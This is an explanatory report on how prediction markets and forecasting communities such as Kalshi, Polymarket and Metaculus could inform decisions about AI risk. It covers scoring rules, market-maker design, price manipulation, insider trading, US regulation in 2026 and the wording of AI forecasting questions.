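# Prediction markets and forecasting communities as tools for institutional decisions about AI risk

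## What forecasting markets and communities are, and which AI decisions they could inform

Prediction markets and forecasting communities combine many people's judgments about a future event into a single probability, which anyone can later compare with what happened. Researchers developed these methods mainly on elections and world politics. Since at least 2020, forecasters have also applied them to questions about artificial intelligence, such as when a system will reach a given level of ability, how soon AI will do most AI research, and how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. Governments, AI companies and research funders face decisions that depend on the answers, but how much they can rely on these forecasts is an open question.

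### Probability forecasts and their scores

A probability forecast gives the chance of an event as a number from 0% to 100%. "AI will probably transform programming soon" does not qualify, because no outcome would clearly count against it. A forecast needs a question with a date and resolution criteria, which are written rules for deciding whether the answer is yes, no or a particular value. Metaculus, a forecasting website, compares these rules to a legal contract between the people who answer. It considers "When will the United States collapse?" too vague and prefers a question about the country's score in the 2050 edition of a published index of freedom.

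The second question is answerable, but it is also narrower than the worry behind the first. Questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people, involve the same trade. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, point out that a platform has to choose concrete, verifiable criteria for AGI, and that these usually describe something easier to reach than the general idea. (Their report comes from the research organisation RAND. By its own account language models drafted most of the text, and the researchers checked and revised it.)

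Once a question has an answer, a scoring rule turns the forecast and the outcome into a number. The most common rule is the Brier score. Honner (2023) explains in *Scoring Rules and the Brier Score* that it began as a measure of error in weather forecasts. For a yes-or-no question, the score is (p − o)², where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not, so lower scores are better.

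Suppose a forecaster gives a 70% chance that a certain AI bill becomes law this year. If it does, the forecast's Brier score is (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09. If it does not, the score is (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49. A 50% forecast scores 0.25 either way, so the 70% forecast does better by 0.16 if the bill becomes law and worse by 0.24 if it does not. Forecasts of 70% therefore score better on average than forecasts of 50% only if the events happen more than 60% of the time. Some tournaments add the squared errors for "yes" and "no" together, which doubles these scores.

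The score on one question reveals little about a forecaster, because an event with a 70% chance fails to happen three times in ten. Many questions are needed to measure calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often events happen. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* describes a calibrated source as one whose 70% events happen roughly 70% of the time. A calibrated forecaster can still be uninformative. If half of all questions of some kind resolve yes, a person who says 50% every time is perfectly calibrated but gives a decision-maker no help in telling which ones will. On the Brier score, where lower is better, a calibrated forecaster who always says 50% averages 0.25, one who says 70% or 30% averages 0.21, and one who says 90% or 10% averages 0.09.

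A proper scoring rule encourages honesty because forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. Some plausible rules lack this property. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the example of a rule that awards forecasters the probability they placed on the correct outcome. Under that rule, a person who believes an outcome is 70% likely expects 0.58 points from saying so, but 0.70 from claiming certainty. Under the Brier score, which is proper, the same exaggeration raises the expected error from 0.21 to 0.30.

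### Four sources of forecasts

In a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay a fixed sum if a stated event happens. On the large American platforms the sum is $1, so a price of $0.70 implies a probability of roughly 70% (International Business Times UK, *Prediction Markets Continue to Grow in Prominence With the US Midterms*). Traders who think the true chance is higher have a reason to buy, and their buying raises the price. Kalshi and Polymarket are the two leading real-money markets. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission, the US regulator of futures trading, supervises Kalshi and the American branch that Polymarket opened in late 2025, but not Polymarket's international site. The companies decide which questions to list, and a question that nobody wants to bet on produces no useful price.

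Some prediction markets use play money instead of cash. On Manifold, the best known of these, people bet with a currency called mana, which they cannot convert into money, and compete for standing among other users. Anyone can create a market there, so it is easy to open a question about an obscure AI benchmark (a standard test of what models can do), but traders have less to lose from being careless than they would with real money.

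Forecasting platforms involve no trading. Members of Metaculus enter a probability directly, and the site scores them when the question resolves. Its headline figure, the community prediction, is the median of members' forecasts, with more weight on recent ones. The incentives are public rankings, interest in the subject and, in some tournaments, prizes, rather than trading profits. Good Judgment Open groups its questions into themed competitions and, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)*, ranks people by how much more accurate they were than the crowd. A confident trader with a large account can move a market price a long way, but one member with an extreme view shifts a median very little, even if that member knows something the others do not.

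Forecasters on all these sites select themselves, whereas the organiser of a recruited panel chooses the participants and asks them all the same questions. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies forecasting methods, runs the panels that matter most for AI. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together superforecasters and domain experts for months of structured debate about threats to humanity. Superforecasters are generalists with a proven record of accuracy on short-term, mostly geopolitical questions, while domain experts are chosen for their knowledge of the subject, whatever their forecasting record. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel tracks expert opinion on AI over time and published its first results in November 2025.

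Panels allow comparisons between groups, which an anonymous crowd does not, but they do not establish which group deserves more trust. AI researchers mostly lack forecasting records and superforecasters lack technical knowledge, and Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for weighting one kind of expertise against the other on AGI. Large surveys of AI researchers resemble panels and reach many more people, but they usually collect opinions without scoring the respondents afterwards.

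### From the Iowa markets to 2026

The Iowa Electronic Markets began in 1988, after polls failed to predict Jesse Jackson's win in Michigan's Democratic presidential contest. Three economists at the University of Iowa, Robert Forsythe, Forrest Nelson and George Neumann, wondered whether a market in political "futures" would predict better, and that June they opened one to about 100 investors from the campus (University of Iowa, 2016). Each of the first contracts paid $2.50 times a candidate's share of the vote, according to the data notes for the Iowa Electronic Markets' *1988 Presidential Election Market*, so its price showed the share that traders expected, not the probability of winning. Iowa later added a winner-take-all contract, which pays $1 if a candidate wins the popular vote and nothing otherwise, so its price can be read as a probability. The university runs the markets for research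 and teaching and limits each trader to $500 per election cycle.

Hopes for wider use grew in the following decades. In 2007 the economist Kenneth Arrow, the psychologist Daniel Kahneman and other scholars signed a statement saying that prediction markets could "substantially improve public and private decision-making". An essay in Asterisk (2026) retells this history; its author was once chief technology officer of Metaculus and now runs a company that sells AI forecasts. Google, Microsoft and the CIA tried internal markets on a small scale.

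The largest public experiment came from the US intelligence community. Between 2011 and 2015, its research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), paid five university teams to find the best ways to elicit probabilities from crowds and combine them, and the teams competed in four annual tournaments. *Improving Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, written by members of one team, the Good Judgment Project, reports that thousands of volunteers gave the project more than a million numerical forecasts on subjects from pandemics to trade talks. One question, from September 2011, was who would be inaugurated as president of Russia the next year. By scoring the forecasts, the project could identify the people who repeatedly did well, and they became the first superforecasters. When IARPA (2017) released the data, it reported, among other findings, that the averaged forecasts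 of the people with the best past accuracy beat those of individual forecasters.

Metaculus appeared as the tournaments ended. According to the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement, the physicists Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin and the data scientist Max Wainwright founded it in November 2015. Aguirre had also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies, including AI. AI has been one of Metaculus's main subjects.

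Real-money markets remained small for longer. Kalshi launched in July 2021 with weekly questions on COVID-19 cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of $8,000 each. Pew Research Center's *Prediction markets’ trading volume doubled between May and July* (2026) puts combined monthly trading on Kalshi and Polymarket at $0.8 billion in July 2024 and $53 billion in July 2026. Politics made up about 91% of trading in July 2024 and under 2% in July 2026, when sport accounted for 79%. Very little of the trading concerns AI. The Asterisk essay, which examined markets on both platforms from January 2024 to early March 2026, found dozens that track AI. The $25 million traded on which company would have the best model on a given date is under 0.05% of the two platforms' trading in July 2026 alone.

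### Decisions that turn on a probability

A forecast is useful to a decision-maker if a different number would lead to a different choice. Suppose a precaution costs C and would lower the chance of a loss L from p₀ to p₁. For someone who weighs only expected costs, it is worth taking when (p₀ − p₁) × L is greater than C. If the loss is 200 times the cost of the precaution, a reduction of more than half a percentage point is enough. People who agree on the forecast may still disagree on the policy because they value C and L differently, as in Sarma and colleagues' example of a government official and a venture capitalist weighing security risks against the benefits of innovation. The formula also requires two probabilities, while most published forecasts give one. Sarma and colleagues observe that knowing an event has a 20% chance is of little help to an official who needs to know whether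 a particular action would change that chance. The official needs a pair of conditional forecasts, one for the outcome if the policy is adopted and one for the outcome if it is not.

The first decision is whether to restrict a model's release. A company with a new model, or a government with power over it, can allow general access, limit access to selected users or hold the model back. The relevant forecasts are the chance of a specified harm within a year of general release and the chance of the same harm under limited release. The harm might be a cyberattack that exceeds a stated level of damage and in which the model gave substantial help. Both forecasts have to account for rival models, because a restriction prevents little if attackers can get equivalent help elsewhere. Sarma and colleagues argue that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is a concern from the moment it exists,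 so evaluators need access before deployment. Public forecasters have no such access, so they would be estimating the behaviour of a system they have never seen.

Company safety policies raise a similar problem over a longer timescale. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each adopted a framework that ties stronger protections to specific dangerous capabilities, and someone has to decide where to set the capability thresholds. That decision depends on the probability of serious harm if a model has the capability and existing safeguards stay as they are. Preparation also depends on the probability that a model will cross the threshold before the stronger safeguards are ready. Sarma and colleagues suggest concrete signals for reassessing plans, such as AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own, but warn against letting such signals trigger responses automatically.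 AI systems have already passed professional exams without any dramatic change of policy, partly because people disagreed at the time about what the milestone meant. Forecasting questions can reduce such disputes by fixing the criteria early, though whoever writes them must still guess which measurement will matter.

Legislators need probabilities for a range of dates more than a single expected year. If a law takes three years to go from draft to enforcement, the decision about when to start depends on the chance that the capability in question arrives within those three years. A median forecast of 2040 doesn't provide that, since it is compatible with either a 3% or a 20% chance of arrival by 2029. How much the date matters also depends on the kind of law. Sarma and colleagues argue that security rules should respond to demonstrated capabilities and assume the shorter of the plausible timelines.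 Help for displaced workers can wait for visible effects on employment, but the administrative systems needed to deliver it take years to build. They weigh early action against compliance costs that favour large incumbents and research that never takes place, which are real losses but hard to measure.

Forecasts could help funders of AI safety research decide how to divide their budgets. *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind*, an early Science News report on Metaculus, gave the hypothetical example of pandemic research funders consulting forecasts on whether bioterrorism, laboratory escapes or natural outbreaks deserved most concern. A public agency or foundation that funds AI safety research could similarly ask for the probability of an AI catastrophe from each cause, and for estimates of how much each probability would fall with more research. A catastrophe here means an AI-caused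 event that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. The funder would also want the probability that advanced AI arrives before a long project can finish, since Sarma and colleagues concede that on the shortest timelines most of the research they recommend would come too late. A funder can check forecasts about next year's models before its next round of grants, but forecasts of catastrophe will not resolve in time to show which forecasters deserved its trust.

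## How a prediction market produces a probability, and how it fails

How well a contract's price works as a probability depends on how the market matches orders, how much money traders can make, and what they know.

### How orders become a price

The large real-money markets use an order book, a public list of offers to buy and sell. Suppose a contract pays $1 if Congress passes a certain AI bill this year. Traders are offering to sell 100 contracts at 70 cents, 300 at 72 cents and 400 at 78 cents, and the best offer to buy is 68 cents. A new trader who has followed the bill closely gives it an 80% chance, so each contract is worth 80 cents to her. She buys the cheapest 400 for $286 and expects to gain $34. She doesn't buy the 78-cent contracts, because an expected gain of two cents each barely covers fees and risk. Instead, she leaves an open offer to buy more at 74 cents. Her trading has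 moved the midpoint between the best offers to buy and sell from 69 to 76 cents, which raises the market's apparent probability from 69% to 76%.

The exchange pairs a person who pays 70 cents for "yes" with one who pays 30 cents for "no", holds the dollar, and gives it to whoever turns out to be right. It takes no side in the trade. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC)'s proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026) contrasts this with legal sports gambling, where the betting company usually controls the odds.

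When few people trade on a question, the displayed price can mean very little. If the best offer to buy is 20 cents and the best offer to sell is 60 cents, a website may show the midpoint, 40%, or the price of the last trade, which could be weeks old. A trader whose estimate lies between 20% and 60% has no reason to accept either offer. The gap is wide because people who leave offers standing lose money whenever someone better informed accepts them, so they protect themselves by offering worse prices. There may also be too little profit to attract anyone better informed, since the newcomer's expected $34 would not pay for an afternoon spent reading draft legislation.

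### Paying for information with a market scoring rule

The economist Robin Hanson designed a way for a sponsor to pay for forecasts on such questions. A program offers to trade with anyone at any time, and the sponsor covers its losses. *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (Hanson, 2003) explains that this "market scoring rule" works as an automated market maker when there are many traders and as an ordinary scoring rule when there is only one.

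In the logarithmic version, the program counts the contracts it has sold on each outcome. With qᵢ for the number sold on outcome i, it computes a cost function:

C(q) = b ln Σ exp(qᵢ/b)

A trader whose purchase changes the counts from q to q′ pays C(q′) − C(q). The current price of outcome i is

pᵢ = exp(qᵢ/b) / Σ exp(qⱼ/b)

so the prices of all the outcomes always add up to 1. The sponsor chooses b, which sets how much money it takes to move the price.

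Suppose b is 100 and the question has two outcomes. Before anyone trades, both prices are 50% and the cost function is 100 ln 2, or $69.3. A trader who thinks "yes" has a 70% chance buys "yes" contracts until their price reaches 70%. That takes 84.7 contracts, since exp(84.7/100) is about 7/3 and 7/3 divided by (7/3 + 1) is 0.7. The cost function has risen to $120.4, so she has paid $51.1, an average of about 60 cents per contract. If the answer is yes, she collects $84.7 and gains $33.6. If it is no, she loses the $51.1. Given her 70% estimate, she expects to gain $8.23 on average. This is the most she can expect to gain, because every contract she bought cost less than 70 cents and any further contract would cost more.

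If a second trader then moves the price from 70% to 90% and the answer is yes, the sponsor pays that trader a net $25.1 as well. The total of $58.8 (the two rounded gains add up to slightly less) is what a single trader would have earned by moving the price straight from 50% to 90%. The sponsor's total payment therefore depends on the opening and closing forecasts, however many people contributed. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) describes this as groups costing no more than individuals. With n outcomes that start at equal prices, the sponsor can lose at most b ln n, which is $69.3 here. Hanson favours the logarithmic rule partly because a bet on event A given event B leaves the probability of B unchanged, which is useful for conditional markets.

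A government agency that wants a forecast on an obscure AI question can choose b based on what a specialist would want to earn for studying it. Suppose she would need a day and would expect $500. If her research is likely to justify moving the price from 50% to 70%, she would expect to earn only $8.23 at b = 100, so the agency needs a b of about 6,080. It could then lose at most about $4,200 on that question, or about $84,000 on 20 such questions. A smaller b would reduce the possible loss, but at b = 100 a careless trader could move the price 20 points with about $50.

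Traders have less incentive to correct the prices of rare events. Suppose the price of a serious AI accident starts at 1% and a specialist finds that the true chance is 2%. With b at 100, correcting the price earns her 39 cents on average, about a twentieth of what the move from 50% to 70% would earn, although the doubled risk may matter far more to the agency. The agency's maximum loss is also larger, because it depends on the lowest opening price. If an outcome that opened at 1% occurs, the agency can lose up to b ln 100, or 4.6 times b.

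A subsidy pays people to look for information and to trade on what they already have. If the relevant facts are available only inside an AI company, the subsidy would probably go to that company's employees. An American agency would also face a legal obstacle, because a real-money market open to the public must register with the CFTC as an exchange. The agency could instead pay professional traders to keep offers open on an existing exchange, or run its own market with play money or prizes.

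### When the price equals the average belief

A price combines traders' beliefs, but the weight of each belief depends on how much money the trader stakes. *Interpreting the Predictions of Prediction Markets* (Manski, 2006) works out what can be inferred from a price if every trader has the same budget, cares only about expected profit and stakes the whole budget. Traders who think the probability is above the price p buy "yes" and get 1/p contracts per dollar. Those who think it is below p buy "no" and get 1/(1 − p) contracts per dollar. The numbers of "yes" and "no" contracts must match, which happens only when a fraction p of the traders think the probability is above p.

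From a price of 70 cents, we can therefore infer that 70% of these traders think the chance is above 70%, but not how far above. The average belief could be as low as about 49%, if the optimists are barely above 70% and everyone else thinks the event impossible, or as high as about 91%, if the optimists are certain and everyone else is just below 70%. For a price of p dollars, the average lies between p² and 2p − p². At 5 cents, the range is 0.25% to 9.75%, which is too wide for an official deciding whether a rare danger justifies an expensive precaution.

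Traders in real markets rarely bet everything they have on one contract. In *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006) showed that the price equals the wealth-weighted average of traders' beliefs if traders have logarithmic utility, meaning they value a given percentage change in wealth equally whether they are rich or poor. Such a trader with wealth w and belief π buys w(π − p)/(p(1 − p)) contracts at price p, where a negative number means "no" contracts. Suppose one trader has $1,000 and believes 80%, while another has $3,000 and believes 60%. At 65 cents, the first wants 659 "yes" contracts and the second wants 659 "no" contracts, so the market clears. This price is below the simple average of their beliefs, 70%, because the richer trader's belief counts three times as much. Wolfers and Zitzewitz also found that the price usually stays near the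 average belief under a broad range of other assumptions.

Their result gives some reassurance that prices reflect what traders think, but only if people trade solely on their beliefs. Some people trade for insurance, and the CFTC counts protection against losses from events among the main purposes of these markets. A company that would lose $1 million if a new AI law passed might sensibly pay 25 cents for a contract it considers worth 20 cents. If enough companies did so, the price would overstate the chance of the law passing. Even a perfect wealth-weighted average of beliefs would be a poor forecast if the wealthiest traders were badly informed, and the only way to learn how often that happens is to compare prices with outcomes.

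### How accurate prices have been

Elections provide the most direct comparison between real-money prices and a rival method. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) scored Kalshi and Polymarket against poll-based forecasting models for the 2024 US elections. In the national presidential race, every market-based forecast beat every poll-based model. Polymarket and Kalshi also had the best Brier scores in each state examined, ranging from 0.084 to 0.250 for Polymarket and from 0.094 to 0.281 for Kalshi. In the hardest states, the markets did no better than a constant forecast of 50%. Because state results in one election tend to go the same way, these comparisons provide much less evidence than the same number of independent ones would.

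The study also reports two results that count against the markets. A trader who bet according to FiveThirtyEight's forecast for control of the House of Representatives would have earned 32 cents per dollar staked at Kalshi's prices and 40 cents at Polymarket's. Kalshi's markets on individual House districts, which ran for only six days, were less accurate than its larger markets. The study attributes this to low trading volume, which left traders little to gain from correcting a wrong price. Most AI questions attract an amount of money closer to that of a House district market than a presidential one.

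The favourite-longshot bias distorts prices at the extremes. Contracts on unlikely events cost too much, and contracts on likely events cost slightly too little. *Makers and Takers* (Bürgi, Deng and Whelan, 2025) found this bias in a study of more than 300,000 contracts on Kalshi. Prices were informative and became more accurate as the deadline approached, but people who bought contracts below 10 cents lost more than 60% of their money on average. At that rate of loss, an event priced at 5 cents happens about 2% of the time.

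Someone who enjoys a small bet with a large prize will buy a 2-cent contract even if it is overpriced, and other traders have little incentive to correct the price. Betting against it means putting up 98 cents to gain 2, a return of about 2% before fees, which is poor if the question stays open for a year. A price of 2 or 3 cents on an AI disaster may therefore show little more than that traders consider it unlikely.

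Price errors vary in size and even direction from subject to subject. *Time-Varying Favorite-Longshot Bias in Polymarket Weather Markets* (2026) reviews earlier findings that weather markets have an especially large bias, and warns that a platform-wide average can hide differences between subjects and between early and late prices. *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom* (2026) studied 353 million trades in 429,000 yes-or-no contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket, and advises interpreting a price in light of how similar contracts have performed at the same distance from the deadline and with similar trading. Kalshi's overall record is therefore a weak guide to an AI question that resolves in three years. A fair test would need many resolved AI contracts with comparable deadlines, but few long-dated AI contracts have resolved so far.

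### Moving the price on purpose

If officials rely on a market price, people affected by their decision have a reason to distort that price. The usual reply is that distortion costs money, because a manipulator who pushes the price away from the true probability offers everyone else a profitable trade. The more manipulators traders expect, the more effort they will put into finding such trades.

In *Information Aggregation and Manipulation in an Experimental Market*, Hanson, Oprea and Porter (2006) tested this reply in the laboratory. They gave traders partial information about an asset's value and promised some of them extra payment for raising its price. These manipulators bid higher, but the other traders adjusted the prices they would accept, and the market remained about as accurate as without manipulators. The design favoured the market in one important way, because the other traders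 knew that manipulators were present and wanted to raise the price.

Traders outside a laboratory usually know neither. In *How Manipulable Are Prediction Markets?*, Rasooly and Rozzi (2025) made trades that shifted the price in a random direction in 817 markets on Manifold, a play-money site. The effect shrank over time but was still visible 60 days later. Markets were harder to manipulate if they had more traders, more trading, or outside probabilities to compare with the price, such as a bookmaker's odds. Manifold's users can't earn money by correcting mistakes, so its prices probably recover more slowly than Kalshi's or Polymarket's would. But a typical market on an AI policy question has few traders and no outside odds.

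Large bets have influenced a real-money market too. *Trading Strategies and Market Microstructure* (Rothschild and Sethi, 2016) examined trading on Intrade, an Irish exchange, in the two weeks before the 2012 US presidential election. One trader placed about a third of all the money bet on Mitt Romney, and lost it. It was impossible to tell from the records whether the trader wanted to make the race look closer than it was or simply expected Romney to win.

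Manipulating the subsidised market described earlier could be cheap. Suppose the true chance that a model causes a specified harm is 20%, and its developer wants a regulator to see 5%. With b at 6,080, the developer must spend about $8,400 on "no" contracts to move the price to 5%. Since it will usually win those bets, its average loss is only about $850. If other traders push the price back, it can repeat the purchase at an average loss of another $850. A delayed release could cost the same company many millions of dollars. Honest traders would need enough money to oppose the developer every time and enough confidence to bet against the company that knows the model best.

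An agency can make it more expensive to distort a market's price by increasing the subsidy, using a price averaged over several weeks and requiring large traders to identify themselves. It can also treat the price as one piece of evidence among several, which lowers the reward for distorting it. These measures do little against a person who can influence the event itself. For example, an employee who helps choose a model's release date can bet on a date and then argue for it in meetings.

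### Trading on inside information

Trading by insiders is a different kind of problem, in that it tends to make prices more accurate. On most AI questions that attract money, the people with the best information work for the companies the questions are about.

OpenAI fired an employee for using confidential information to trade on prediction markets, including Polymarket, according to Tech Times' *OpenAI Fires Employee Over Alleged Polymarket Insider Trading* (2026), which relied on reporting by WIRED. OpenAI did not disclose the person's name or the trades. Polymarket records trades on a public blockchain under pseudonymous addresses, known as wallets, so outsiders could look for suspicious patterns. Unusual Whales, a financial analytics firm, flagged 77 positions in 60 wallets on events involving OpenAI, such as the launches of GPT-5 and its video generator Sora. In November 2023, soon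 after the board removed Sam Altman as chief executive, a new wallet bet on his return, made more than $16,000 and then stopped trading. Thirteen new wallets bet over $309,000 in the hours before OpenAI announced its web browser. The pattern is suspicious, but it does not prove that any of these traders worked at OpenAI, since a journalist, a supplier or someone who guessed correctly from rumours could have made the same bets.

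In a more serious case involving government secrets, federal prosecutors in April 2026 charged Gannon Ken Van Dyke, a master sergeant in the US Army's Special Forces, with using advance knowledge of an American operation in Venezuela to bet about $33,000 on Polymarket. He allegedly gained more than $400,000, which implies that he paid an average of about 8 cents per contract. This Week in Gambling's *US Senate Passes DEATH BETS Act* reported that he had pleaded not guilty and that his trial was set for 7 December. ABC 10 News San Diego's *Kalshi scrutinizing long-shot bets that correctly predicted Trump’s next press secretary* (2026) describes Kalshi's review of a handful of much smaller bets on a White House appointment.

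Hanson and other economists have argued that markets should welcome such traders, since a market exists to reveal what people know. The benefit depends on timing. A price jump just before a product launch gives the public only a few hours' notice. If an employee knew that a model had failed a safety test and traded months before the company admitted it, the public would gain a warning it might not otherwise get. A decision-maker would still have to distinguish that trade from one based on a rumour or intended to manipulate the price, because an order does not show why the trader placed it.

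An accurate price can also do harm by revealing a secret. Landymore argues in *Insider Trading on Polymarket Is Revealing Military Secrets* (2026) that insiders' bets broadcast military plans to the world. An AI company also has good reasons to keep some secrets, such as an unrepaired security flaw. Insider trading also gives employees a reason to leak, to delay a launch, or to keep quiet about a problem until they have placed their bets.

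Insider trading has a mixed effect on a market's accuracy. Traders who expect to lose to insiders will trade less or demand better prices, which widens the gap between offers to buy and sell. The price may then be excellent on the last day but poor during the preceding months, when a policymaker could have used it. A company that wants its employees' forecasts can avoid much of this by running an internal market where they may legitimately trade on what they know, but the company then decides whether outsiders see the prices.

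### American law in late 2026

Federal law treats many event contracts as derivatives, like futures on wheat or interest rates. Under the Commodity Exchange Act, an exchange registered with the CFTC can list a new contract by certifying that the contract complies with the rules. Vladeck explains in *262. Sports Bets, Swaps, and the Kalshi Mess* that the exchange needs no advance approval and that the contract stays listed unless the agency acts. An exchange could therefore add a question about AI within days.

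One provision of the act, often called the Special Rule, lets the CFTC block contracts it finds contrary to the public interest. Davis Wright Tremaine's *CFTC Issues Prediction Market Notice of Proposed Rulemaking on Public Interest Determinations* (2026) lists the activities the provision covers: anything unlawful under federal or state law, terrorism, assassination, war, gaming, and similar activities that the agency may add. Under the statute, the CFTC "may" block such contracts, but a 2011 regulation prohibited exchanges from listing them.

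On 4 December 2026 the CFTC approved a rule that replaces the broad prohibition with a framework for judging contracts. It takes effect 60 days after publication in the Federal Register, according to Hindustan Times' *US backs prediction markets with new rules on betting*. The factors in the agency's June proposal included how much useful information a contract's price would provide and how vulnerable the contract was to abuse. K&L Gates' *Rewriting the Rulebook* (2026) quotes the proposal's preliminary view that all contracts involving terrorism, assassination and war are "highly likely to be against the public interest". The agency's reasons included the risk that people would trade on confidential information and the difficulty of settling such contracts clearly.

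Washington Examiner's *War, high school football, and refs* reports that the June proposal judged whether a contract "involves" one of these activities by the event that settles it. A contract on how much crude oil passes through the Strait of Hormuz would not involve war, even though fighting could change the answer, because it settles on commercial shipping. By the same reasoning, a contract on an AI model's benchmark score or on the passage of an AI law would be acceptable. A contract that pays if criminals use AI to shut down a power grid settles on an unlawful act, so the CFTC could block it. Forecasters could instead ask about a related measurement, such as the number of hours without power, but the answer would not show whether AI was responsible.

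Congress may impose a stricter ban. On 19 November 2026 the Senate passed the DEATH BETS Act, which would prohibit contracts tied to death, terrorism, assassination and war. Its supporters argue that current law gives the CFTC too much discretion, according to The Block's *Senate passes 'Death Bets Act' to ban prediction market contracts* (2026). The House has until the session ends on 3 January 2027 to pass it. The bill would bind companies registered with the CFTC, and This Week in Gambling notes that it adds the deaths of individuals to the activities already covered. A contract on an AI catastrophe would settle on a death count, so it would probably be illegal on those companies' exchanges. Public disapproval can also lead an exchange to remove a market without a law. Earlier in 2026 Polymarket removed one on the detonation of a nuclear weapon after criticism on social media.

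The largest legal dispute is about sports contracts, but its outcome could affect everything else the exchanges list. State governments argue that Kalshi runs an unlicensed gambling business, and the CFTC replies that it alone has authority over registered exchanges. In April 2026 the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit sided with Kalshi against New Jersey. In late August the Ninth Circuit ruled that Nevada could regulate Kalshi's sports contracts, and a week later New Jersey asked the Supreme Court to resolve the dispute (WYSO, *New Jersey asks Supreme Court to resolve fight over Kalshi's future*, 2026). By November, according to Vladeck, a third appeals court had joined the split and three petitions were before the Supreme Court. Utah prosecutors had also charged Kalshi and its two founders with felonies, a day after the CFTC sued to stop the state from enforcing its gambling laws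 against the company.

The CFTC has meanwhile strengthened its claim to regulate event contracts. In October it proposed to include them in its definition of a swap, a type of derivative under its jurisdiction (Tupikova, 2026, *CFTC Carves Licensed Sportsbooks Out of the Swap Definition*). In November it set permanent requirements for reporting trading data, which should help it detect manipulation (CNA, *CFTC finalises permanent data-reporting rules for event contracts*). The December rule defines "gaming" as the game itself, not betting on a game, and Kalshi's general counsel expects this to defeat one of the states' main arguments (The Block, 2026, *CFTC moves to cement sports betting oversight with public interest rule*). The casino industry expects the courts to reject the agency's position. Most of Kalshi's trading is on sport, so a defeat in court would threaten the income that supports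 its smaller markets, including those on AI.

### The AI questions that attract money

Traders have bet on which company will have the best AI model on a given date, when OpenAI will release a product and whether Altman will keep his job. Polymarket has typically settled the "best model" question with a public leaderboard, where users see pairs of anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The price is therefore a forecast of which model those voters will prefer, and it contains little information about whether a model can help an attacker or carry out AI research.

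The Asterisk essay's total of $25 million for "best model" markets over two years comes to about $1 million a month across both platforms. A single Kalshi contract on the fate of Iran's supreme leader reportedly drew $54 million, more than twice that total. Trading volume also overstates how much money backs a price, because each resale of a contract adds to the volume.

These AI markets suit a commercial exchange because they resolve within weeks or months, concern companies that many people follow, and use a result that anyone can look up. Regulators and AI companies mostly need forecasts of rarer and later events, such as a major cyberattack. An exchange earns little from questions about such events, and the law may forbid those that settle on a crime or on deaths. Most published probabilities for these events therefore come from forecasting platforms and recruited panels, where a question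 can stay open for years without any bets.

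## How forecasting communities write questions, score forecasters and combine forecasts

A forecasting platform has no trading to determine how much weight each forecast gets, so its staff need rules for rewarding accuracy and combining forecasts. They also need questions whose answers will be clear when it is time to resolve them.

### Resolution criteria and the events they miss

In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel of experts and superforecasters when the US, the UK or the EU would first restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034, according to the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government issued an export-control directive that suspended all foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic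 models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The directive did not count as a restriction on initial release because Anthropic had already released both models.

The difference between a blocked release and a suspension would hardly matter to a European bank that had built its software on Fable 5, but a developer deciding whether to spend a year on a model that a government might block would care about exactly the event in the question. The wording also affected the forecasts. Some panel members expected a late date because governments usually regulate how people use a system, not whether a company may publish it. Someone with that view could have predicted the June directive and still given the question a low probability.

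A broader question, such as whether a government will restrict any AI system in any way, would have covered the directive, but a trivial order could also resolve it. It is better to ask several narrow questions, such as one each on blocked releases, later suspensions and models that companies withhold voluntarily. Each extra question takes forecasters' time, so whoever commissions the forecasts has to know which events would change the decision.

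Criteria for general AI are even harder to write. A user named Anthony opened *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested* on Metaculus in January 2020, and about 1,700 people had forecast on it by late October 2025. An earlier copy of the question, *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, requires a single system to pass four tests. It must converse well enough to win the Loebner Silver Prize, which goes to a program that judges cannot tell from a person. It must score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, which test common sense with ambiguous pronouns. It must reach the 75th percentile on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, with fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. And it must learn to explore all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* in the equivalent of less than 100 hours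 of play.

An AI system could do a large share of office work before anyone checked whether it met these conditions. The Loebner competition last took place in 2019. A company that trains its models on much of the web would struggle to show that it had kept to the limit on SAT exams in the training data. The criteria also accept a credible statement from the developers instead of a demonstration. If people disagree about a system, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote. Forecasters are therefore partly predicting which tests people will bother to run and how these three people will interpret the results.

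Some questions never get an answer. Metaculus resolves a question as "ambiguous" if nobody can establish what happened, and "annuls" it if the facts are clear but the criteria don't cover them. Forecasters receive no score in either case. For the questions it considers most important, the site can name a person or group in advance to decide how they resolve. This makes an answer more likely, but forecasters then have to predict the judgement of that person or group as well as the event.

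### Why honest forecasts score best

Suppose Metaculus posts the release question with a deadline at the end of 2028. A member who believes the chance is q and enters p expects a Brier score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Her forecast doesn't affect the second term. The first term is a square, so it reaches its minimum of zero only when p = q. Because lower Brier scores are better, her best strategy is to enter the probability she believes.

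Under the formula, an error of ten percentage points worsens the expected score by 0.01, whether the forecaster says 40% when the true probability is 50% or 1% when it is 11%. The second error is much worse for an official preparing for a rare disaster.

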